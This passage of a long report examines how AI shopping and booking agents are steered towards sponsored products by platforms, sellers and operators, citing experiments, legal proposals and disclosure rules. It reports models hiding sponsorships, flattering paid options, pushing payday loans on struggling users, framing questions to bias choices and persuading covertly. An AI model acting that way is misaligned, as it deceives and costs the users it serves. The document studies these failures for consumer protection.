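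The number of options probably explains why sponsorship had such different effects. Sponsorship barely mattered in Liu's test, where the agent had six options and was told to take the cheapest suitable one. CAVEAT's standard tasks had about 70 products, and a harder set had 2,112 across 88 pages. On the harder set, GPT-5.6 Sol with a lot of reasoning found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with steering. In every steered run, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. Even if a stronger model resists sponsored labels, it can still choose badly because the platform controls which products it sees.

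### When platform and sellers exploit the same bias

Platforms and sellers can make each other's manipulation more effective without ever communicating. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, models a market with one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The word "vertical" refers to companies at different stages of a sale, in contrast to rival sellers who fix prices. The agent scores each product like this:

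score = (weight of quality × quality) − (weight of price × price) + bias

The bias term includes bonuses for a prominent position and for the platform's endorsement. It also includes a bonus for manipulative wording, multiplied by the visibility of the product's position. The multiplication links the platform's placement of products to the sellers' wording. If hotel C's wording adds one point at the top of the page, it may add only a third of a point halfway down. Paying for the top position therefore increases the wording's effect, so a seller with more effective wording has reason to pay more for that position.

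The platform chooses how much to rank products by payment instead of quality, and the sellers choose how much to pay and how hard to manipulate. Each tries different options over 20,000 rounds and learns to repeat whatever earns the most, without needing to know that the agent is biased. Affonso measures the result by consumer surplus, the quality of the product the agent buys minus its price.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
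|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects added up. Affonso argues that competition law isn't ready for this, because authorities usually look for evidence of coordination and there is none here.

The surprising gain when only sellers learn depends on the model's assumption that better products earn higher margins. Their sellers can then spend more on manipulation, which helps good products win as long as the platform ranks by quality. Economists have similarly argued that advertising can be a sign of quality if only good products earn back its cost. But in ACES a seller needed just one request to a language model, which almost anyone can afford, and a fake shop that delivers nothing has the highest margin.

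The simulation used this formula in place of real language models, so its percentages are not forecasts. Its more useful result is that sellers' manipulation harmed consumers only when the platform ranked products entirely by payment. When quality had a third of the weight, manipulation left consumers slightly better off. A real market probably wouldn't have such a sharp threshold, but the result is a good reason to examine the platform's ranking before the sellers' descriptions. Position bias alone accounted for about four-fifths of the harm, and the extra harm from joint exploitation disappeared when Affonso removed the agent's biases.

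### What an agent can do to protect itself

Comparing options only on verified attributes removes most opportunities for manipulation. Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea with an agent that writes a fixed list of the user's requirements and preferences before browsing. Before buying, the agent can also call a verification tool, which makes it explain why it has searched enough and look for missing facts that could change the result.

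With these additions, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the best product in 67% of runs, up from 12%. Putting the same advice in the prompt instead raised the rate to only 30%, even though the agent took nearly as many steps. On the tasks with 2,112 products, the additions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 0% to 80%. Most of that gain came from the verification tool, since the fixed list alone raised the rate to only 7%. Runs with the additions took about 2.6 times as long. The additions did little for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, until the researchers trained it to use them.

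These agents verified facts against the marketplace's own pages, which worked because everything there was true. They would need another source if a seller were dishonest. An agent can check on a map that hotel C is five minutes from the venue, but it has no equally reliable way to check that the hotel is quiet. An agent that counts only verified attributes may therefore have to ignore what the traveller cares about most.

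Removing promotional text takes fewer resources but is less effective. Liu's filter helped only a little. Cuvin and colleagues used a second model to flag deceptive elements and instruct the agent to avoid them, which reduced their success by 29% on average, compared with 12% for a general warning. Flagging worked well against urgency and claims of popularity, but less well against misleading wording, which looks like the rest of the page. A filter can also delete useful information, such as an offer of free cancellation, and it doesn't help the agent find a hotel that the platform has put on page 40 of the results.

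Checking the seller's identity would stop many fake shops. The agent could compare the web address with the one in a company register, or ask the user before paying a seller it can't trace. These checks would put new and small businesses at a disadvantage, because they leave few traces even when they are honest. An agent that excludes every seller it can't verify would also deprive its user of some good options. And an identity check can't establish whether a real hotel's claims are true, such as Hotel C's claim to be quiet.

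The most general defence is to treat a seller's claims as those of an interested party, and to consider how likely the seller would be to make the same claim if it were false. This is better than marking down everything with a sponsored label, which would sometimes rule out the best hotel for the hurried traveller. Suppose that 50 of 100 hotels are quiet. If 45 of the quiet ones and 40 of the noisy ones call themselves "peaceful", a hotel that uses the word has a 53% chance of being quiet, barely more than one picked at random. If 30 quiet hotels and three noisy ones promise a full refund to any guest kept awake by noise, a hotel that makes this promise has a 91% chance of being quiet.

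### Selection rules that sellers can learn

Those percentages will hold only until the hotels react. If agents start to favour the word "peaceful", the noisy hotels that don't already use it will add it, and it will soon carry no information. Sellers will be tempted to adapt in this way to any selection rule they know about, though doing so may leave them all worse off. Buecheler and colleagues cite research on search assistants in which each seller had a reason to plant manipulative text, but recommendations fell for every product as more sellers did so.

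Keeping the rule secret offers little protection. The seller's model in ACES had access only to the page and the sales figures, not the shopping agent's instructions, and it still found wording that worked. Secrecy would also stop users from seeing the criteria the agent uses to choose for them.

The refund promise is more durable because it costs a noisy hotel more than a quiet one. Suppose hotel B earns $40 from each $170 booking and has to refund 5% of its guests. Refunds cost it an average of $8.50 per booking, so the promise is worth making if it brings in enough extra guests. A noisy hotel that refunds half its guests would pay an average of $85 per booking in refunds and lose $45 overall, so it does better not to make the promise. But a fake shop can promise refunds it will never pay, so the agent should give the promise weight only when a card company or the platform can return the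 money.

An independent measurement can also stay reliable when sellers try to manipulate it, provided that faking a good result costs them more than earning one. A hotel might offer its quietest room for a noise test, so the inspector should choose the room. If the hotel's cheapest way to pass is then to install thicker windows, its response to the agent's rule helps the traveller sleep.

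## Conflicts of interest in the company that runs the agent

An inspector's noise test helps the traveller only if her agent gives weight to the result, and the operator decides whether it does. An operator that earns more from a noisy hotel has a reason to leave the test out. Sellers and platforms can influence an agent only through the text it reads, but the operator writes its instructions, chooses its model and builds its tools.

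### How a commission changes the booking

An operator has a conflict of interest when it would gain from a choice that is worse for the user than an available alternative. The conflict exists as soon as the money is on offer, even if the operator doesn't act on it.

For the price-minded traveller, hotel B scored 5.45 and hotel C scored 4.95. If the operator adds a bonus to C's score because C pays a commission, any bonus above 0.5 points makes the agent book C. The switch costs her $12.50, which is the value of half a point under her weights.

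Suppose C pays a 10% commission, or $19.50, and the other hotels pay nothing. An operator that values a dollar of its own as much as a dollar of hers would add 0.78 points to C and book it. An operator that values its own dollars half as much as hers would add 0.39 points and still book B. The hurried traveller would get C in either case, because C leads by 1.75 points without any bonus. The same commission can therefore harm one user without affecting another.

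The operator's incentives also depend on how the hotels pay it. If all three paid a 10% commission, the operator would earn only $2.50 more from C than from B. A flat fee of $15 from every hotel would remove its reason to prefer one, but the operator would still lose the fee whenever the agent advised against booking. The operator could also share the commission. If it passed $15 on to the price-minded traveller, C would cost her $180 and score 5.55, so booking it would be faithful to her preferences.

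The conflict is harder to avoid when the operator also owns the platform. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites as well as from Amazon. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether Amazon's advertising relationships affect the recommendations.

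### Loyalty, and whether the law requires it

An operator is loyal if it acts for the user's benefit in the task she has delegated and gives no weight to its own gain. The law of agency imposes a duty of loyalty on people who act on behalf of others. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* gives the example of an estate agent, who can't represent both the buyer and the seller of a house because one wants a low price and the other a high one.

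This duty is stricter than the definition of a faithful choice. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing. By the same reasoning, an operator that secretly added a bonus to C would be disloyal to the hurried traveller too, even though she got the right hotel.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that existing law imposes the duty on AI agents or their operators. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The company behind it probably isn't one either, because a principal must have direct control over an agent's actions. They therefore use agency law as a template and want Congress to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents.

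*AI Agents are not ready* takes a more sceptical view of applying agency law. It argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour, so there is no simple pair of agent and principal. It also argues that AI agents can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and that the threat of liability can't deter them. Much of this is an objection to placing the duty on the software. Genasci Smith and colleagues also reject that approach, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The more serious difficulty for their proposal is that if one company trained the model, another wrote the instructions and a third supplied the hotel data, a court may be unable to tell which of them caused a bad booking.

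The proposed duty has four parts. Companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- prevent steering towards their own products or partners that materially undermines the user's interests;
- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- obtain her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

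The duty would cover only what the user had delegated. It would apply first in regulated sectors such as health care and finance, so a hotel agent might not have this duty for some time.

The word "materially" could also leave a large gap. An operator that added 0.4 points to every paying hotel would change the booking only when two hotels had close scores, and no traveller with the price-minded weights would lose more than $10. Over a million bookings, that could still add up to a lot of money. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that enforcement is also difficult because users can't see this kind of steering and usually lose too little to sue, and they want regulators involved as well. The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

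Consumer groups make a similar demand without settling the legal question. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you", and calls for legal, technical and design guarantees of loyalty. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a report by Sally Hubbard that would accept a weaker rule, letting an agent work for a corporation if its users understand that it does.

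### What models do when the operator has sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a company that earned a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring those airlines but didn't require it. In the main experiment, the model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost a little over half as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that the airlines' reputations would not bias the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

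This was one of seven situations in which the company's interest differs from the user's.

| Situation | What would serve the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants a recommendation, and the sponsored flight costs nearly twice as much | Recommend the sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book with an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bring up a sponsored flight | All did so at times, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did |
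| The agent describes both flights | Lie about the sponsored flight or flatter it | None misstated the facts, but Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always flattered it |
| The user might distrust a sponsored suggestion | Keep quiet about the sponsorship | Models kept quiet 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leave out the price | Models left it out 21% of the time on average |
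| The user asks for help with a maths problem | Send the user to a sponsored study service | All tried to solve the problem, but Grok 4.1 Fast also advertised in 47% of replies |
| The user is in financial trouble and the sponsors are payday lenders | Suggest a loan | Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, and the others did at least 60% of the time |

In the main experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%.

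Models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time on average to users who seemed wealthy, judging by details such as their occupation, and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. The sponsored flight cost several hundred dollars more without offering any benefit, such as greater comfort, that might have justified recommending it to wealthier users. Reasoning widened the gap, mainly by raising the rate for wealthy users by 17.5 percentage points. When users had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time.

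To separate the model's concern for the user from its concern for the company, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, then fitted the choices to a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = baseline + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where zero is an even chance. A high β means the model gives weight to the user's loss, which the formula treats as smaller for a richer user. A high γ means the model gives weight to the company's earnings. Most models responded to the user's loss, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

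*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most seven points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but a model like this recommends a sponsor about equally often whatever the sponsor pays. Hotel C could therefore win the booking with a 1% commission, which would bring the operator $1.95 and cost the price-minded traveller $12.50.

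### Whether the models were only following instructions

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objected that the study shows only that language models follow instructions, which is good for safety. It also pointed out that the study isn't evidence that ChatGPT or any other real product steers its users.

The second point is right, because the study shows what would probably happen if an operator gave such an instruction, not how many operators give one. The first point explains less than it seems to, because all the models received the same suggestion and responded very differently. In the payday loan test, the prompt's instruction was to promote the lenders when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that followed this carefully would have had little reason to send someone in financial trouble to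 a predatory lender.

Some models also failed to follow instructions that favoured the user. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it at times. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An operator that wants its agent to be loyal to users therefore can't rely on a system prompt instruction and has to test the model it uses.

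Even where the objection holds, it only moves responsibility from the model to the operator. A traveller who pays twice as much for a similar flight is no better off if the model was following instructions.

The percentages are dated. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released several more. In a replication published in May 2026, Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Two Qwen models from February and April 2026 recommended the sponsored flight most often, at 81% and 73%, so the behaviour had not disappeared from newer models. However, both are fairly small and may not resemble the leading closed models.

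The rates also depend on which model scores the replies. Maier and colleagues had three language models score the same 1,000 replies, and the models classified 47%, 65% and 71% of them as sponsored recommendations. Differences of a few percentage points between models in this kind of study therefore mean little.

### A short request that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues then tried four short additions to the user's message, none longer than 30 tokens (about two dozen words).

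| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser, not the booking site's assistant | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

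The result for the table held up under all three judges. An operator instruction in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced them to zero.

The request to disregard sponsorship also helps show that most of the effect in the original study came from the sponsorship instruction rather than from price. The sponsored flight was always more expensive, so the models might have recommended it because they took a high price as a sign of quality. But the request removed nearly all the sponsored recommendations without mentioning price.

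The table may have helped less than the paper's title suggests. The winning request also included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked almost as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table alone. A rule this precise leaves no room for a bonus to sway the choice, but it works only for a user whose preference is that simple. If the hurried traveller asked for the cheapest acceptable hotel, she would get A or B, even though C suits her best.

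A table also can't include hotels missing from the results the agent received. If the operator's search tool leaves out B before the model reads the results, the traveller will see a neutral comparison of A and C. And she has to know to ask for a table. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask, and expect price-comparison services to help those who don't.

They accept that neither remedy would protect the user in the payday loan test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A program counted the promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it also counted warnings as promotions. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to support such a precise estimate, but the true rate is clearly high.

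Someone who urgently needs money may not compare offers, and a table of payday lenders would not show her that she would be better off using none of them. Maier and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only control available here. Claude Opus 4.5's near-zero rate suggests that a model can be trained to refuse, but an operator could also turn down such sponsors, or a regulator could ban the practice.

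### The agent's role and its questions

An operator can make an agent favour sponsors without mentioning any product. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom a shopping agent acted for and found that the assigned role alone can bias it towards sponsors. A line in the system prompt such as "you are the booking site's assistant" may therefore affect which hotel the agent chooses. The user can't fully undo this effect by assigning a different role. In the replication by Maier and colleagues, asking the agent to act as an independent adviser cut sponsored recommendations by more than half on average, but had almost no effect on two of the models.

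The operator can also influence which questions the agent asks. Suppose the agent asks the traveller, "Would you rather be five minutes from the venue or fifteen?" She says five, and it books C. Her answer was true and the booking follows from it, but the agent never asked whether the shorter journey was worth $25 to her.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this method with simulated shoppers in September 2026. Each shopper had fixed, private weights for three product features and honestly answered one question comparing two of those features. GPT-6 Sol wrote the question. A separate recommender then received the two products, the question and the answer, but no information about which product had a sponsor.

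One example shows how little a shopper's answer may reveal about their preferences. Headphones A and B have equal battery life, but A is much better on one other feature and B is much more comfortable. The agent asks whether comfort matters more than battery life, without mentioning the feature on which A is better. Two shoppers both say comfort, and the recommender chooses B for both. On a scale where higher is better, B is worth 0.80 to the first shopper and A is worth 0.53, while B is worth 0.525 to the second and A is worth 0.76. The two conversations are identical, so nobody could tell from reading them which shopper got the wrong headphones.

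Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. When Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product but that the model should remain helpful, no choices changed. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70% of the time. Twelve shoppers ended up with a worse choice and none with a better one. A simple statistical recommender showed the same 30-point increase, so the increase came from the question rather than from how the language model chose.

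The harmful questions came from an explicit instruction, so the experiment shows that the method works but not whether agents use it unprompted. All the cases also followed the same simple template. The mild hint had no effect here, although a suggestion had a large effect in the study by Wu and colleagues. It is unclear whether this is because GPT-6 Sol is a newer model or because it only wrote a question and didn't recommend anything.

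*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" that the search company Perplexity sold and has reportedly phased out. These suggested what the user could ask next rather than asking about her preferences, but they also directed the conversation towards an advertiser. Qiu and Mei note that such cases are hard to judge, because advice like "check reviews before buying" might be neutral or might promote a particular review site.

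### Removing the conflict or limiting it

Charging users a subscription removes the operator's reason to favour sponsors, provided that the operator doesn't also take commissions. An operator that charges a traveller $20 a month could still earn a $19.50 commission from hotel C. A flat fee also creates a different conflict, because each extra search costs the operator money and brings in no extra revenue. The agent might therefore check only three hotels when thirty are available.

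Subscriptions leave out people who can't or won't pay. When OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) mathematically models a monopolist that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising in each of its plans. In the model, advertising pays for useful service to some people who would otherwise get none. But it also makes the middle plans worse, and because premium users then have a weaker alternative, the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. In some cases consumers as a group do best under a moderate limit on advertising, because a total ban removes the money that pays for the cheapest plans. These results are theoretical, and competition could change them.

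A company can also keep advertisements but separate them from the answers. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and its advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to Ji and colleagues. Li's experiment shows that the separation must cover more than the part of the system that makes recommendations. The recommender had no information about sponsors but still favoured them, because the part that wrote the questions did have that information. The search tools need the same separation, and so does the company's choice between versions of its model, since it could keep whichever version earned more. Separation is easier for a chatbot, which can show an advertisement below its answer, than for an agent that returns one finished booking, because the agent can only advertise through the choice itself.

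Auctions can keep out some of the worst advertisements. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, designed one in which advertisers bid for a place in a chatbot's reply and each has to meet a minimum bid:

minimum bid = value of the ad-free content / relevance of the ad

If the ad-free content is worth 60 cents on this scale, an ad with a relevance of 0.3 has to bid at least $2 a click, and one with a relevance of 0.1 at least $6. Under the payment rules, each advertiser does best by bidding what a click is worth to it. In experiments, the replies stayed closer to the ad-free version than under an earlier auction design, and each ad earned more.

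However, a rich enough advertiser can still buy a place for a barely relevant ad. Quality here means similarity to the reply without ads, not benefit to the user. A reply recommending C might count as very similar to one recommending B if the wording is nearly the same, but the price-minded traveller would still lose $12.50. This kind of auction is therefore better suited to deciding which ads appear in a long reply than which hotel an agent books.

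The most direct remedy is an agent that belongs to the user, who writes its instructions and pays its costs. Consumer Reports imagines a "personal consumer advocate" for everyone, which could also organise collective action. User ownership removes the operator's conflict of interest, but the agent can still make mistakes, and the company that trained its model may have interests of its own. The agent also needs access to shops. Amazon blocks outside agents and offers its own, so a customer who wants an agent to search there has to use one run by a company that also sells the products.

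## What telling users about sponsorship achieves

An operator that keeps its commissions can at least tell users about them. Regulators have relied on disclosure for decades, partly because it leaves the business model alone and lets each user decide how far to trust the advice. The argument that disclosure protects users has four premises:

1. The label reaches the user.
2. She notices it.
3. She understands what it means for the advice she is getting.
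4. She corrects for it, by as much as the payment changed the advice and no more.

Telling users about sponsorship may not be enough for them to correct for it. Suppose an agent recommends hotel C to two travellers and tells both that C pays a commission. The traveller who cares most about price should switch to hotel B, but the traveller in a hurry should stay with C, which suits her best anyway. Neither can tell from the disclosure whether the payment changed her recommendation.

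### What the rules require

US law treats hidden advertising as a form of deception. In its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and likely to affect what they do. The FTC looks at the "net impression" an advertisement leaves, and any disclosure must be prominent and clear enough to overcome a misleading impression. People expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so one that doesn't clearly disclose paid rankings deceives them. FTC staff call "clear and conspicuous" a "performance standard, not a font size", so there is no required type size.

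Two of the FTC's older cases apply well to agents. In the 1960s it examined a newspaper column that advertised restaurants but was written like a feature article. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" beside the column, but warned that some advertisements resemble articles so closely that they deceive readers even with the label. An agent's sponsored recommendation may likewise read exactly like its honest ones. In the 1970s the FTC acted against an encyclopedia company whose salespeople got into homes by posing as researchers. It later cited the case for the principle that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth afterwards. An agent that mentions its commission only after booking a room might have the same problem.

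According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label every ad, name the party behind it and explain to users why they are seeing it.

The US FTC took comments until July 31 on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy and the steering of AI output, according to Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the proposal as letting a company disclose that its system puts other objectives ahead of the user's request, but not bury the disclosure in the terms of service. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Magaziner, would require AI tools to disclose sponsored content. The FTC's approach protects users' expectations but not the quality of the choice, so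 an operator that clearly announced a preference for its partners might comply and still send the price-minded traveller to C.

### How a label gets lost on the way

These rules assume that a person sees the ad and its label together, as on a web page. An agent often receives the ad in a tool result, which the model reads and the user normally doesn't. The label is just text in the model's input, and the model may repeat it, reword it or leave it out when it writes its own message. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, models often didn't mention sponsorship.

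In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues took a census of servers that supply agents with tools through the Model Context Protocol. They found 101,363 open endpoints (addresses where a server answers without a login) and sent test queries to the tools that were safe to call. They found evidence of ads on 579 endpoints, or 0.57%. Tools on 226 of these endpoints returned a total of 6,499 ads during the test. The researchers compared each ad with five elements from the EU and US rules.

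| What the ad disclosed | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| A separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| The reason for showing this ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

About two thirds of the links (64.9%) also hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the server owner's site. An agent would have to open such a link to find out where it led. Ad blockers would help little, since the standard list that many of them use matched only 4.5% of the links.

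Adding "buy" to a query changed the ads about as much as changing its topic did, so the servers tailored their ads to the user's intent. But each tool disclosed the same amount whatever the query, even when the user was about to spend money.

Ads for agents are therefore still rare, at least on open servers. The researchers couldn't inspect the 159,724 endpoints that require a login, and their census counted an unused server the same as a popular one. Most of the ads they could attribute were affiliate links, which earn the server's owner a commission if the user buys. Some may lead to results the server would have returned anyway. The missing labels are still a problem, because a commission gives the owner a reason to include one hotel and leave out another.

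Pouryousef and colleagues propose a machine-readable mark on each ad in a tool result. It would label the item as sponsored and give the advertiser, the reason the server selected the item, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The app could then display this information beside the item regardless of what the model wrote. They want the mark in the protocol because server owners had inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers, so a standard for advertising networks would miss many ads.

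This would stop a model from dropping the label, but the server's owner would still have to declare the payment honestly. An app could catch some omissions by looking for affiliate codes in the links. It couldn't catch a commission that hotel C pays directly to the agent's operator, because that payment never appears in a tool result. If the agent books without asking, the user also wouldn't see the mark until the booking is done.

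### Ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT avoids the problem by keeping ads out of the model's text. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below a response. A separate system selects the ad, and the model can't see it unless the user shares it. Each ad has a menu explaining why the user was shown it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a second format, and Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that by November ChatGPT was showing ads while it generated images. SEO-Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) noted in June that the label had been shortened from "Sponsored" to "Ad".

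Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an outside audit in which Emma Lurie and colleagues used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads. They found that the ads were "clearly separated" from the response text and that accounts simulating lower-income users were more likely to get ads, though they couldn't tell why. Users could not detect such a pattern from an explanation attached to a single ad.

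A clear layout makes the ad recognisable, but it can't show whether advertising affects the answer above it. Other companies also separate ads from answers differently. Google allows ads within its AI-written search summaries in some markets, as well as above and below them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

### Whether people notice and understand the label

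Many people miss an ad when it is part of the answer. In an experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) put targeted ads into a chatbot's replies. Even with a disclosure, 49% didn't notice any ads. Participants rated the replies with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads, but the disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator therefore has a commercial reason to make its disclosure easy to overlook.

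In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most informative test of disclosure in shopping. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be the sponsored ones. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time and was based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

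| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without raising suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% |

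The conversation itself made little difference, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did about as well for sponsors as the search page. Sponsors' share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. All five models complied, with no significant differences between them.

Salvi and colleagues also asked people who had noticed bias to pick out the favoured books. They scored each person by the share of those picks that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% with the persuading chatbot, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% when the chatbot tried to avoid suspicion. Most failures to identify sponsored books came from people who noticed no bias. In the labelled group, 87% of the books people picked out were sponsored.

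The warning stated that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and the "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of these. Yet 60% of that group said they had noticed no bias. Some of them may still have noticed the labels, since the question was about bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the label but didn't connect it with the way the chatbot was arguing.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, more clearly distinguish noticing a label from understanding it, although they studied politics rather than shopping. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. On a 100-point scale, people moved 12.6 points towards the policy without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, so inattention doesn't explain why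 it failed to reduce the shift. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group also realised they were talking to an AI, so the label gave most people no new information.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their views moved only 6.3 points. The content of a disclosure therefore seems to matter more than whether people see it. But this group saw all three parts of the disclosure together, and the order to hide the goal may have alarmed them most. An honest operator has no such order to reveal, so a plain statement about its commission might have less effect.

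### Whether people correct for it

Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points less common with the labels, at 55.5% compared with 61.2%. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may still help. The two groups were also in separate studies about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. But even a 15-point fall would have removed less than half of the 34-point increase that persuasion produced over the chatbot's neutral listing.

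One reason may be that the label marked only the sponsored book, while the chatbots also swayed readers through their descriptions of the others. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots described sponsored books at greater length and with more enthusiasm, but that caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted whether a reader chose a sponsored one. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. If they reflect what swayed people, a reader who discounted the praise for the labelled book would still have believed the lukewarm remarks about the rest. Similarly, a traveller may distrust the agent's enthusiasm for C and still accept its comment that B is "fine, though some guests find it a bit far".

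The chatbots used much the same tactics with and without the label, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. They were following strong instructions to persuade, so these percentages show what an operator could achieve, not what shopping assistants do now. The stakes were also low, and someone spending $195 of her own money might pay more attention to a label.

Less influence isn't necessarily better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the change in people's views may have been justified. Halving that change doesn't show that their views became better founded. Similarly, the hurried traveller would overcorrect if she rejected C just because it was sponsored.

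A disclosure would be much more useful if it described how the payment affected the recommendation. The price-minded traveller's agent could write: "Hotel C pays us $19.50 if you book it. Without that payment we would have recommended B, which costs $25 less and is ten minutes further away." The hurried traveller's agent could truthfully say that it would have recommended C anyway. To write either message, the operator would have to rerun the recommendation without the payment. The operator would have little reason to publish the first message, because many users would then book B.

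### A preference betrayed or a preference formed

After choosing a book, each participant in Salvi and colleagues' experiment could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33% | 32% |
| Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 30% | 27% |
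| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 38% | 32% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 39% | 34% |
| Chatbot with instructions to avoid suspicion | 38% | 33% |

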